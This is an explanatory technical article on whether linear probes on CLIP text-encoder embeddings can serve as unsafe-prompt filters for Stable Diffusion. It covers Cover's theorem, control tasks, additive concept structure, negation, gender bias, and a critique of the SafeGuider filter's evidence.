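# Linear separability of concepts in CLIP text encoders and its use as a safety signal

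## What a CLIP text encoder produces and what linear separability means

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI published in 2021. One network turns an image into a vector, a long list of numbers. The other, the text encoder, does the same for text. Training gives an image and a matching caption similar vectors. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion use the text encoder to convert the user's prompt into vectors that guide what the generator draws.

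Several research groups have found that a linear classifier applied to these vectors can often distinguish prompts that ask for sexual, violent or hateful images (called "unsafe prompts" here and usually labeled NSFW in papers) from ordinary ones. The generator has to compute the vectors anyway, so the classifier adds almost no computation, and the groups propose using it as a prompt filter. A linear classifier divides the space of vectors with a flat boundary. If some flat boundary puts every unsafe example on one side and every benign example on the other, the two sets are linearly separable.

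### Contrastive training

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. They first tried training a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned slowly. So they switched to the easier task of matching each image in a set of 32,768 to its caption.

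The two encoders turn image i into a vector uᵢ and caption j into a vector vⱼ, both scaled to length 1. The product uᵢ·vⱼ is then the cosine of the angle between them, and serves as the similarity. This gives an N × N table in which the true pairs lie on the diagonal. Training multiplies every entry by a learned factor k and minimises, for each image,

−log( exp(k uᵢ·vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(k uᵢ·vⱼ) ),

which is small only when the right caption scores far above all the others. A mirror-image term does the same for each caption against all the images, and the loss averages the two. Matching pairs move together and mismatched ones apart, hence "contrastive".

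CLIP's training uses no labels for unsafe content. If the text vectors of explicit prompts end up separate from the rest, that is a by-product of matching captions to images. The loss also uses only one of the vectors the encoder produces for each caption, which matters when an image generator uses the others.

### From a prompt to its vectors

Most work on prompt filters concerns the text encoder of the CLIP model ViT-L/14, whose name describes its image encoder. Radford and colleagues report that the text encoder has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, and a width of 768 numbers per position.

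The encoder's tokeniser puts the prompt in lower case, splits it into words and word fragments from a vocabulary of about 49,000, and adds start and end markers. The released model has 77 positions (the paper mentions a cap of 76), so the markers leave 75 for the prompt, and padding fills any that are unused. Each token becomes a vector of 768 numbers, to which the encoder adds a vector for its position. The vectors then pass through 12 layers. In each layer, attention heads give every position a weighted mixture of information from other positions, and a small network transforms the result at each position separately. The heads run in parallel with separate weights.

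A causal mask in the text encoder lets each position attend only to itself and the positions before it. Radford and colleagues kept the mask to leave open the option of starting from a pretrained language model or adding a language-modelling objective. Because of the mask, the vector at "dog" in "a dog chasing a ball" cannot depend on "ball". The end marker comes after every word, so its vector can draw on the whole prompt, and CLIP uses that vector as the summary.

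Two kinds of output come out at the top:

- The token embeddings are the full table of 77 vectors, one row of 768 numbers per position.
- The end-of-text embedding is the single row at the end marker. CLIP normalises it and multiplies it by a matrix P to bring it into the space it shares with images, again of 768 dimensions. Papers also call it the pooled or EOS embedding.

Some experiments use the end-of-text embedding before multiplication by P, and others use it after. The choice makes little difference to a linear classifier because w·(Px) = (Pᵀw)·x, so any flat boundary after the projection corresponds to one before it. Rescaling vectors to length 1 is not linear, however, and can change which examples a flat boundary can separate.

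Stable Diffusion version 1 reads the whole table of token embeddings, and does not read the projected summary. Its model card, Hugging Face's *stable diffusion v1 1*, describes the encoder as fixed and pretrained, so nobody adjusted CLIP's weights for the new job. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGuider*, trace the rest of the route. A network called a U-Net starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At every step it consults the 77 rows through cross-attention, in which each region of the emerging picture forms its own weighted mixture of the rows. The U-Net makes two estimates of the noise, one with the prompt (c) and one without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

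noise estimate = ε(z) + η [ ε(z, c) − ε(z) ],

where z is the current noisy picture and η is typically 7.5.

So a filter on the end-of-text embedding reads only one of the 77 rows that shape the image. That row can contain information from the whole prompt, but the words also affect the image through their own rows and through the padding rows, which come after the end marker and can contain information from the whole prompt too. The training loss was not applied directly to the final vectors in those other rows. Experiments are needed to show whether they carry the same information in the same form.

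### The linear probe and its errors

A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher fits to the internal vectors of a model while leaving the model itself unchanged. For a vector x it computes the score

s(x) = w·x + b,

with 768 weights in w and one constant b, the bias. The filter flags the prompt if the score is above zero, or above some other threshold that the operator picks. The points with s(x) = 0 form a hyperplane, the 768-dimensional counterpart of a line in a plane, and w points straight out of it. When papers speak of an "unsafe direction", they usually mean a w of this kind.

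Stable Diffusion had a filter of nearly this form for images in 2022. The weights of this "safety checker" were added to CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* repository on 20 August of that year. The code, Hugging Face's *safety_checker.py* (2023), compares the finished image's CLIP embedding by cosine with 17 fixed concept embeddings and three "special care" ones. It returns a black image if any of the 17 cosines exceeds its threshold. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) found the filter's false-positive rate too high for measuring fine edits but acceptable for warning users.

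At a given threshold, a filter's true-positive rate is the share of unsafe prompts that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts that it flags. Neither rate depends on how common unsafe prompts are, so a filter with good rates can still be wrong about most of the prompts it flags. For example, if 100 of 10,000 prompts are unsafe, a filter with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5% flags 95 unsafe prompts and 495 benign ones, so about five in six flags are wrong.

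The AUROC, which doesn't require choosing a threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt scores above a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5, and 1.0 means that some threshold separates the two sets perfectly. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, it doesn't reflect a uniform shift in scores. If every score rises by the same amount on a new kind of prompt, the AUROC stays the same, but the false-positive rate at the old threshold may rise sharply, which an operator would notice at once.

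### Three ways to fit the probe

The simplest method computes the mean vector of the unsafe examples, μ₁, and that of the benign examples, μ₀, and sets w = μ₁ − μ₀. The bias puts the boundary halfway between the means. This method needs no optimisation, but it ignores how widely the examples scatter around their means.

Linear discriminant analysis corrects for the scatter within each class. It assumes that both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, in which case the best classifier is exactly linear, with w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which prompts vary a lot within both classes. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the means differ by 1 on each axis and that the variance within each class is 100 on the first axis and 1 on the second. The difference of means weights both axes equally, so noise from the first dominates and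 the AUROC is about 0.56. Discriminant analysis relies almost entirely on the second axis and reaches about 0.76. However, it requires estimating Σ, which has 295,296 distinct entries in 768 dimensions. With fewer than 770 examples, the estimated matrix has no inverse and must be stabilised, for instance by adding a small constant to the diagonal.

Logistic regression models the probability that a prompt is unsafe as 1 / (1 + exp(−s(x))), without assuming anything about how the embeddings in each class are distributed. It picks the w and b that make the observed labels most likely. On linearly separable data, no finite w and b are optimal, because once a hyperplane classifies every training example correctly, scaling up w and b always improves the fit. In practice, a penalty on large weights stops this growth, and the strength of the penalty helps determine which of the many separating hyperplanes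 the method selects.

Two papers can therefore both report "the" unsafe direction of the same encoder and mean rather different vectors.

### Why separating the training set proves so little

A hyperplane that perfectly separates two classes in 768 dimensions is unremarkable. In two dimensions, a straight line can sort three points into two classes in all eight possible ways, provided the points do not lie on one line. With four points there are 16 possible ways, and a line can produce at most 14 of them.

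The general count is known as Cover's theorem, after the information theorist Thomas Cover. Let C(p, N) be the number of ways in which a hyperplane through the origin can split p points in N dimensions. The points must be in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds the points one at a time. Every old split survives the arrival of a new point. If a separating hyperplane can pass exactly through the new point, a tiny nudge puts the point on either side, and that split counts twice. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension. Hence

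C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1),

and working this back to a single point yields

C(p, N) = 2 × [ (p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1) ].

The hyperplane of a probe with a bias need not pass through the origin. *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) handles this by adding a coordinate that always equals 1, which raises N by one, to 769 for a CLIP embedding. When p is at most 769, the bracket contains every binomial coefficient, so C(p, N) equals 2ᵖ, the number of possible labellings. A hyperplane can therefore separate 769 prompts in general position without error, even if a coin toss decides which ones are labelled unsafe.

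The effect continues beyond 769 points. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, put the natural capacity of such a family of surfaces at twice its number of free parameters, which is 1,538 points here. Exactly half of all labellings are separable at that size, and the share drops sharply around it. By the normal approximation to the formula, about 99.99% of random labellings are separable at 1,400 points, and fewer than one in 10,000 at 1,700.

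Cover also asked whether a separable training set determines the class of a new point. He called a new point ambiguous if one hyperplane that separates the training data puts it in one class and another puts it in the other. With random labels and 768 or fewer training points in 768 dimensions, every new point is ambiguous. With 1,536 training points, his formula still gives a probability of about 96% that a new point is ambiguous.

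Real prompts are easier to classify than Cover's result suggests, because it ignores that prompts in the same category tend to cluster and that training methods tend to place the boundary in the middle of the gap. Real embeddings are also unlikely to be in general position. If they lie close to a subspace of 100 dimensions, for example, the guarantee covers only about 101 points. A perfect split of several thousand varied prompts therefore rules out luck, but the probe may still have picked up something other than unsafe content, such as the length of the prompts or the website they came from. With a few hundred prompts, a perfect split of the training set is not evidence of anything, and only the score on prompts held out from fitting counts.

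### Control tasks

Even a good held-out score can overstate what a representation contains, because the probe itself can learn the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a measure called selectivity to account for this. They tested probes that predict parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. These labels carry no linguistic information, so a probe can predict them only by memorising words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

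A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes had almost the same accuracy on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer could have got most of its score by memorising. This is one argument for keeping probes linear, and it applies equally to filters that put a small neural network on top of CLIP embeddings.

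*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the use of control tasks with random labels. It reports a probing method that scored high on such a task (74.48%), which would normally indicate low selectivity, although other tests suggested it was the most selective of the methods compared. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that the representation cannot help a probe learn random labels. In fact, the vectors encode the identity of the word, which makes those labels easier to learn. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the vectors, so a probe that takes a lot of effort to fit scores worse.

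The obvious control for prompts is to shuffle the labels at random, as *Refit the Probe* (2026) did for sequence models trained on small formal tasks. On the parity task, the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. Shuffling is a useful check for leaks in the experiment but a weak one for memorisation, because if each prompt occurs only once, the probe has no memorised labels to recall at test time. Random labels are a harder test when they are assigned to something that recurs. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gave each position in a chain of reasoning its own random label, because its probes might simply have been reading a vector's position. It compared the real and control probes by subtracting AUROCs rather than accuracies. The equivalent for prompts would be one random label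 per template, key word or source.

On safety data, a probe can have high selectivity without detecting unsafe content. Suppose all the unsafe prompts come from one web forum and all the benign ones are photo captions. A probe that detects only the forum's style will score very well on held-out prompts and fail on shuffled labels, just as a probe that detects unsafe content would, so its selectivity will be high. A recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), takes high selectivity to indicate that the representation encodes the target property, which is too generous for safety data.

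### Decoding, use and transfer

People tend to infer more from a high probe score than it shows. They use it to support at least three claims, which need different experiments to test.

One is that unsafe content can be decoded from the vectors. Held-out accuracy or AUROC, well above a suitable control, supports this.

Another claim is that the generator uses what the probe decodes. Classification scores can't establish this, because the probe and the U-Net process the same embedding separately. Cross-attention in the U-Net first multiplies each row of the embedding by fixed matrices. If those matrices mapped the direction w to zero, the probe could still decode the concept perfectly, but the image would not depend on the component along w. To test the claim, researchers can intervene by subtracting only that component from the embedding, generating the image again and checking whether the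 unsafe content is gone.

The remaining claim is that the probe transfers to prompts unlike those in its training set, such as prompts from other sources or in other styles. Researchers call this mismatch a distribution shift. A random split into training and test prompts is a weak test of transfer because both halves share the same quirks. A leave-one-dataset-out test, which fits the probe on all sources but one and tests it on the source left out, is more informative. Two kinds of prompts should have their own test sets. Safety-adjacent benign prompts are allowed requests about subjects, such as medical emergencies or combat sports, that are close to forbidden ones. They test whether the probe has learned more than a topic. Adversarial prompts are written to get past a filter, and they test whether the score remains reliable when people try to evade it.

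A prompt filter needs decoding and transfer but not use, because it relies only on a stable correlation between the score and the request. A method that edits the embedding to keep something out of the picture depends on use. In principle, use could also support transfer. If the generator could produce unsafe images only through the direction w, any prompt that succeeded in producing one would have to affect the score, however strange its wording. But the generator receives 77 rows, so it would be surprising if w were the only route.

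## Why concepts form directions in CLIP text embeddings, and what those directions mix together

A linear probe works well when the embeddings of unsafe prompts differ from those of benign ones by a similar shift, whatever else the prompts describe. CLIP's text embeddings come fairly close to this, because the vector for a caption is roughly a sum of vectors for the concepts in it. But such a sum doesn't record which adjective belongs to which noun, and the vector for one concept can point partly in the direction of another.

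### The additive model

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, looked at families of captions that combine options from separate lists, such as "a photo of a" followed by red, blue or pink and then by car or house. They call the embeddings of such a family decomposable if

u(colour, object) = u₀ + u_colour + u_object

for every combination, where u₀ is the mean of the whole family. Captions with more slots get more terms. The formula holds exactly when swapping "red" for "blue" shifts the vector by the same amount for cars as for houses. Real embeddings don't fit perfectly, but finding the best approximation takes only averages: u_red is the mean of all the "red" captions minus u₀. Trager and colleagues call these vectors "ideal words". They differ from the embeddings of the actual words, since u_red captures what "red" does to the captions in that particular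 family.

If a probe with weights w and bias b scores such an embedding, the score splits up in the same way:

s = (b + w·u₀) + w·u_colour + w·u_object.

If an embedding were perfectly additive, each concept would add a fixed amount to a linear probe's score regardless of the rest of the prompt, so the probe would act as a weighted word list. It would still outperform an ordinary word list, because CLIP tends to give synonyms similar vectors, and they would therefore score similarly even if only one of them appeared in the probe's training data.

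### Why matching captions to images favours sums

CLIP's loss treats the probability that caption x belongs to image y as proportional to exp(k u_x·v_y). Taking logarithms gives

log p(x | y) = k u_x·v_y − log Z_y,

where Z_y is the same for all captions. Now take four captions that combine two colours, c and c′, with two objects, o and o′. Adding and subtracting their log-probabilities cancels Z_y:

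k [ u(c,o) − u(c′,o) − u(c,o′) + u(c′,o′) ] · v_y = log [ p(c,o | y) p(c′,o′ | y) / ( p(c′,o | y) p(c,o′ | y) ) ].

If colour and object are independent given the image, so that p(c,o | y) is proportional to p(c | y) times p(o | y), the fraction on the right is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The vector in square brackets is then perpendicular to v_y. If this holds for enough images that their vectors span the whole space, the bracket must be zero. Changing the colour then shifts the text vector equally for both objects, which is the condition for writing it as a colour vector plus an object vector.

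Trager and colleagues prove that the embeddings decompose exactly into sums if and only if the model's probabilities make the factors independent given any image. This condition is strict, but it is often approximately true. For example, a photo of a red car determines the colour and the object separately. They also prove that a weaker condition, on rankings alone, is enough. If the ranking of colours by how well they fit an image never depends on the object named in the caption, and this holds for image vectors in all directions, the embeddings must again be sums.

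The derivation also implies that sums should fail when one word changes what another word means in a picture. Trager and colleagues found a worse additive fit for families containing idioms such as "cold shoulder" and "big apple". With Stable Diffusion 2.1, they compared the prompt "a photo of a green house", in which "house" affects the meaning of "green", with the sum u₀ + u_green + u_house. The sum produced houses that were simply green, because u_green was an average over several objects. They computed this sum on the full table of token embeddings, which the generator takes as input. The test is only a visual demonstration, and sums with harder contexts such as "underwater" or "in a volcano" gave poor pictures.

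Whether a word signals unsafe content often depends on the words around it. "Shoot" means something different in "shoot a wedding" than in "shoot a hostage", so an additive score that counts "shoot" towards violence would also penalise the harmless phrase.

### How well sums fit real embeddings

Trager and colleagues tested CLIP ViT-L/14 on MIT-States, whose images are each labelled with one of 115 adjectives and one of 245 objects. The usual method compares each image with all 28,175 possible captions. Replacing those captions with 360 ideal words raised accuracy on adjective–object pairs from 7.7% to 11.5%, and on objects alone from 47.8% to 50.8%. On UT Zappos, a set of shoe images, pair accuracy fell from 12.4% to 10.8%. So sums of ideal words keep most of the information CLIP uses to match captions to images, although the task is hard and all the pair accuracies are low.

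They also measured the fit directly. On MIT-States, the average squared error of the additive approximation was 0.23, and the average squared distance between captions was 0.78. For the shoes, the figures were 0.16 and 0.58. An encoder with random weights got 0.10 and 0.14 on the shoes, which can't both be right as labelled. Replacing every caption's embedding with the mean would give an error of about half the average squared distance, or 0.07, and the best additive fit can't do worse than that. The figures probably still indicate that the trained encoder is closer to additive than the random one, relative to the spread of its embeddings, but they can't be used to reliably calculate the share of variance explained.

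The random encoder's embeddings were also roughly additive when the captions shared words, since "a red car" and "a red house" have a token in common even before training. For families without shared words, such as king, queen, man, woman, boy and girl, or countries and their capitals, only the trained encoder showed the parallel structure. Anyone who fits a probe to unsafe prompts written from a few templates should therefore also try it on an untrained encoder. If the probe separates the prompts there too, repeated strings may explain much of the result.

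Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) ran a simpler check in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*. They joined two captions into one text, embedded it, and found the weighted sum of the two separate embeddings that came closest to the result. The average weights were 0.59 for the first caption and 0.47 for the second, and the cosine between the sum and the true embedding was 0.88. Because text embeddings have an average cosine of about 0.3 with each other, the sum would have a cosine of about 0.37 even with the embedding of an unrelated caption. The sum is therefore a good approximation, but it leaves nearly a quarter of the true vector's squared length unexplained.

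### Dictionaries of concepts

The SpLiCE method of Bhalla and colleagues takes additivity further and rewrites an image embedding z as a sum of a few word embeddings. The dictionary C holds 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases that are frequent in captions from the web. The method first subtracts the average image vector from z and the average concept vector from the dictionary, because CLIP puts images and texts in separate regions of the space. It then finds the non-negative weights a that minimise

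‖C a − z‖² + 2λ ‖a‖₁.

The second term penalises the sum of the weights, so most weights become zero and typically only 5 to 20 concepts remain.

With 20 to 35 concepts per image, classification by captions was 0.66 accurate on the scene dataset SUN397, compared with 0.67 for the original embeddings. On the object dataset VOC 2007, accuracy was 0.83, compared with 0.92. Bhalla and colleagues also edited single concepts. Removing the weight on glasses and eyewear from portraits lowered the accuracy of detecting glasses from 0.88 to 0.69, but lowered the accuracy for gender only from 0.97 to 0.96.

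However, the reconstructed vectors were not very close to the originals, and often no closer than reconstructions from a dictionary of random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues believe the missing part is non-semantic "noise". A probe can still use that part, for instance to tell sources apart by their style. The paper also offers no direct evidence about sexual content, because the researchers decomposed images rather than prompts and filtered out NSFW captions before building the vocabulary.

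Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) learned the dictionary from the data in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*. For CLIP and three newer models (SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2), they trained sparse autoencoders on 600,000 embeddings of everyday photos and captions. These networks learn to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features. To test whether the features were reproducible, they trained five autoencoders on SigLIP2 with different random seeds and 4,096 features each. Matched features from different runs had an average similarity of only 0.16, but the similarity was 0.92 for the 512 features that accounted for about 99% of the total activation.

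Common concepts such as "red" thus have stable directions, whereas rare ones such as "yaks" may get a different direction in each run. Explicit or violent content must be rare in a set of everyday photos, so such a dictionary's feature for it would be hard to trust. A supervised probe avoids this particular problem because its training set deliberately includes many unsafe examples.

Papadimitriou and colleagues also found that most features were active almost only for images or almost only for text, even when their directions encoded little about whether the input was an image or text. A threshold set for an unsafe direction learned from images may therefore not work on prompts.

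The most recent evidence is from image encoders. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) tests whether a concept keeps the same direction across groups of images that look nothing alike. It reports "fragmented linearity", with more global directions in modern encoders. The same test would be useful for unsafe prompts, with groups such as photo requests, anime tags and literary descriptions.

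### Same words, different pictures

An additive embedding can still record which word goes with which. An encoder could have one vector for "the square is orange" and a different one for "the triangle is orange", and add them up. The information is lost only if "orange" contributes the same vector in both cases, in which case the encoder treats the caption as a bag of words.

The standard test gives CLIP an image of, for example, an orange square and a blue triangle, with two captions, one correct and one with the colours swapped. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reproduced the earlier finding that CLIP treats the concepts as an unordered collection when it matches images with captions. It also found that the embeddings within each modality contain information about which attribute belongs to which object, so the problem is in the matching.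 This helps prompt filters, because a probe on text embeddings doesn't need to compare them with images.

It is less clear how much of that information the text embedding keeps. In *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) trained a language model, T5-large, to reconstruct whole captions from their single-vector embeddings, using about three million captions from the web. They tested it on 18,100 new captions of increasing complexity and counted only exact matches. The exact-match rate averaged 28.5% for CLIP ViT-L/14 and reached 92.9% for a text encoder they had fine-tuned to preserve sentences, so a single vector can hold the information in such captions.

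The table shows the percentage of exact matches for some types of caption. RoBERTa-CLIP is a CLIP model whose text encoder was first pretrained on ordinary text.

| Example of the caption type | CLIP ViT-L/14 | RoBERTa-CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| an orange cat | 81.8 | 17.0 |
| a cat chasing a dog | 37.2 | 48.8 |
| an orange cat and a brown dog | 23.6 | 24.0 |
| a cat to the left of a dog | 17.8 | 34.0 |
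| a cat yawning and a dog stretching | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| a cat that is not orange | 10.4 | 43.8 |
| a cat that is not yawning | 7.8 | 58.4 |
| a cat that is not to the left of a dog | 0.4 | 12.6 |

These scores understate what the vectors contain. ViT-L/14 reached only 33.0% on captions as simple as "a cat", partly because the decoder tended to add details, turning "a tarantula" into "a tarantula in a hand". The decoder may also default to the more likely of two sentences, such as a dog chasing a cat. A filter's single yes-or-no decision is also much easier than reproducing a sentence. But the decoder, T5-large, is far more powerful than a linear probe, so a hyperplane is unlikely to easily capture a relation that T5-large regularly gets wrong. The encoders are from 2023 or earlier, but the weights of ViT-L/14 haven't changed, so the result still applies to filters built on it.

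Kamath and colleagues then compared how well the decoder recovered captions with how well the model matched them to images, using pairs of images whose captions differ in one word. When the decoder got either caption wrong, ViT-L/14 failed to pick the right image for both captions in 96% of cases. When the decoder got both right, the model still failed in 59%. The 59% failure rate fits the 2025 result, since the text vectors in those cases contained the distinction but matching still failed, though the image encoder may also be at fault.

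For a filter, consider two prompts:

- a naked man beside a clothed statue
- a clothed man beside a naked statue

The first prompt is a request for nudity, and the second could describe a museum visit. Suppose a probe has a constant of −2 and weights of 3 for "naked" and 0 for every other word. With purely additive word vectors, both prompts score +1, and no choice of weights can separate them. Real CLIP embeddings depend somewhat on word order, so the scores will differ, but the difference may be small compared with the contribution of "naked". The same weakness affects safety-adjacent prompts, such as a request for a medical illustration of a naked patient with burns.

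### Negation

Suppose the same probe receives "a beach with no naked people". A purely additive embedding gives "no" a fixed vector, and so a fixed number of points. If "no" gets zero points, the prompt scores +1 and the filter flags it. Giving "no" −2 points would lower the score to −1, but the same −2 would apply to every prompt containing "no", whatever it negated. Negation requires "no" to reverse the points of the word it applies to. A linear probe can't do that, so the encoder's layers have to do it before the probe is applied.

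CLIP doesn't seem to represent negation well. Bhalla and colleagues put "not" in front of every entry in their dictionary and compared the new embeddings with the originals, using the openly trained OpenCLIP ViT-B/32. The average cosine similarity was 0.87, or 0.61 after subtracting the mean concept vector. For adjectives and their antonyms, it was 0.72 before the subtraction and 0.14 after. So "not clean" stays much closer to "clean" than "dirty" does. A probe could still detect "not" at a cosine of 0.61, but the original concept evidently remains a large part of the vector.

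The low scores for negation in the table are consistent with this. RoBERTa-CLIP scores much better, which Kamath and colleagues attribute to its pretraining on text. That pretraining presumably helps because image captions rarely mention what is absent. Poor handling of negation is therefore a weakness of particular encoders, and someone building a filter could choose a different one.

Whether the flag on the beach prompt is a mistake depends on what the filter is for. The flag is wrong as a judgement of the request, because the user asked for a picture without nudity. But the image generator receives vectors from the same encoder. If those vectors mostly represent naked people on a beach, the generator may well draw them, and the flag would be right about the image. Papers that label prompts by their wording could therefore label such prompts differently from papers that go by the resulting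 images.

### Women and sexual content

A direction for sexual content may also include concepts that merely occur alongside it. Kazemi, Chegini and colleagues (2024) looked for such associations in *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* by inversion, searching for an image whose CLIP embedding matches a given prompt. They sometimes obtained NSFW images from harmless prompts, including "a beautiful landscape" and prompts with the names of celebrities. This is suggestive, but it doesn't show how a text probe would score a celebrity's name, because inversion also involves the image encoder and a search over pixels can end up at strange images.

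Gender is the most worrying case. Wolfe, Yang, Howe and Caliskan (2023), cited in *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026), concluded that contrastive models trained on web data exhibit sexual objectification bias. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined CLIP with 374 words covering ten types of social bias. It found harmful stereotypes in CLIP and the same stereotypes in a large set of images and captions used to train CLIP models, so the training data is a likely source.

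SpLiCE gives an example of lopsided image data. In CIFAR100, a standard set of small labelled images, the ten most common concepts for the class "woman" included "bra" and "swimwear", while the clothing concepts for "man" were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". Bhalla and colleagues checked the 600 images of women and found that at least 70 showed bikinis, underclothes or partial undress. The concepts described those images correctly, so they aren't evidence of bias in CLIP. But if CLIP's web training images are similar, the contrastive loss will pull "woman" towards sexual content.

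The additive model shows how this could produce false alarms. Let g be the vector that mentioning a woman adds to a prompt, and h the vector that sexual content adds. Suppose that 60% of the unsafe prompts in a training set mention a woman, compared with 10% of the benign ones, and that the two groups otherwise differ only in sexual content. The difference between their means is then

w = h + 0.5 g.

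A harmless prompt that mentions a woman gets an extra

w·g = h·g + 0.5 ‖g‖²

points. The second term comes entirely from the imbalance in the prompts, and would appear even if CLIP had no bias at all. The first is the encoder's own association, which remains when women are equally common in both groups. If a prompt about a male swimmer scores just below the threshold, these extra points could be enough to flag the same prompt about a female swimmer.

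Fitting w by discriminant analysis or logistic regression can reduce both terms if the training set has many harmless prompts about women and many sexual prompts about men. Both methods then give less weight to whether a prompt mentions a woman. This works unless h and g are nearly parallel, which seems unlikely in 768 dimensions.

Trager and colleagues used a related fix when classifying celebrities' hair as blond or dark in images. They averaged the embeddings of male and female versions of each caption. Accuracy for the worst-performing combination of hair colour and gender rose from 72.8% to 83.9%, while average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 85.5%.

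These experiments measured associations and image classification, not the false-positive rate of a prompt probe, so it is still an inference that biased embeddings lead to biased prompt filters. An easy test would be to write pairs of harmless prompts that differ only in "woman" and "man" and compare how often the filter flags each version at its normal threshold. The overall false-positive rate isn't a substitute, because the bias would barely change it if only a few of the benign test prompts mentioned women.

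## SafeGuider: classifying prompts from the end-of-text embedding

SafeGuider is a prompt filter that Qi and colleagues built for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and presented at the security conference CCS in 2025. A small neural network computes a safety score from the end-of-text embedding alone. Prompts that score above 0.5 go to the generator unchanged. For the rest, SafeGuider searches for tokens to remove until the score is high enough, then passes the remaining tokens to the generator. The reported error rates are very low, but the benign and unsafe prompts came from different collections, so it's unclear how much of the score reflects unsafe content.

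### Attention to the end marker

Qi and colleagues first looked for where the text encoder gathers the meaning of a prompt. For each prompt, they checked which token attends most to the other tokens. It was the end marker in 100% of cases, in 2,000 captions from COCO, a dataset of everyday photos, and in P4D, a collection of adversarial prompts.

The causal mask explains most of this result, because each token can attend to one more position than the token before it. If a token spread its attention evenly over the n positions available to it, (n − 1)/n of that attention would go to other tokens. In a 12-token prompt, that share is 1/2 for the second token and 11/12 for the last. An untrained encoder with roughly even attention would therefore probably score close to 100% too.

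Qi and colleagues also report that the end marker's attention is scattered in the early layers and focuses on key words, such as "man" and "umbrella", in the later ones. But the share of attention going to key words rose by less than one percentage point between the first six layers and the last six, from 0.8132 to 0.8214 on the COCO captions and from 0.7467 to 0.7516 on P4D. A better reason to use the end marker's embedding is that CLIP's training loss applies to it directly.

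### Maximum mean discrepancy

The next experiment compared the end-of-text embeddings of one benign and two unsafe collections of prompts. The benign prompts came from Conceptual Captions, a set of image descriptions from the web. One unsafe collection, META, contains readable prompts written by users of image generators. The other comes from MMA-Diffusion, a published set of adversarial prompts. Qi and colleagues' printed example from this category is a jumble of words and fragments.

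They measured the differences with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which relies on a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two vectors are. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) gives its square as

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y),

where x and x′ are drawn independently from one distribution and y and y′ from the other. The value is large when prompts resemble their own collection much more than they resemble the other one. With the kernel k(x, y) = x·y, the MMD is simply the distance between the two mean vectors, which is the length of the w in a difference-of-means probe. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), also picks up differences in spread and shape.

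The MMD from the benign captions was 0.496 for META and 0.993 for MMA-Diffusion. The scale of these values depends on the kernel and its parameters, and Qi and colleagues don't name their kernel. Suppose squared distances are 1 within each collection and 1.5 between them. A Gaussian kernel then gives an MMD² of 0.29 if 2σ² is 1, but 0.09 if 2σ² is 10.

*A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) explains that, in a formal test, an MMD above a threshold indicates that two samples probably come from different distributions. Qi and colleagues report no such threshold, though collections this different would probably exceed one. Identifying which property differs is harder. In the additive model, every concept that is more common in one collection, including artistic styles and camera terms, contributes to the difference between the means. The MMD gives only the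 size of the whole difference, so it can't separate the contribution of nudity from that of "oil painting".

In the remaining comparison, the MMD between the two unsafe collections was 1.000, larger than the MMD between either one and the benign captions. If MMD were measuring unsafe content, they should have been close together. The jumbled wording of the MMA-Diffusion prompts is a more likely explanation for their distance from the other two collections.

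The three values also allow a rough check of whether there is a single unsafe direction. MMD is a distance between means in a space defined by the kernel, so the means of the three collections form a triangle. The angle at the benign corner is about 76°, or 70° if the published values are squared MMDs, and rescaling the values wouldn't change it. The shifts from benign captions to the two kinds of unsafe prompt are therefore far from parallel in that space. Most of each shift is specific to its collection, although a hyperplane could still put both unsafe collections on the same side.

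### What the cluster plots show

Qi and colleagues also plotted the embeddings in two and three dimensions using t-SNE, UMAP and principal component analysis (PCA). They report a distinct cluster for each collection.

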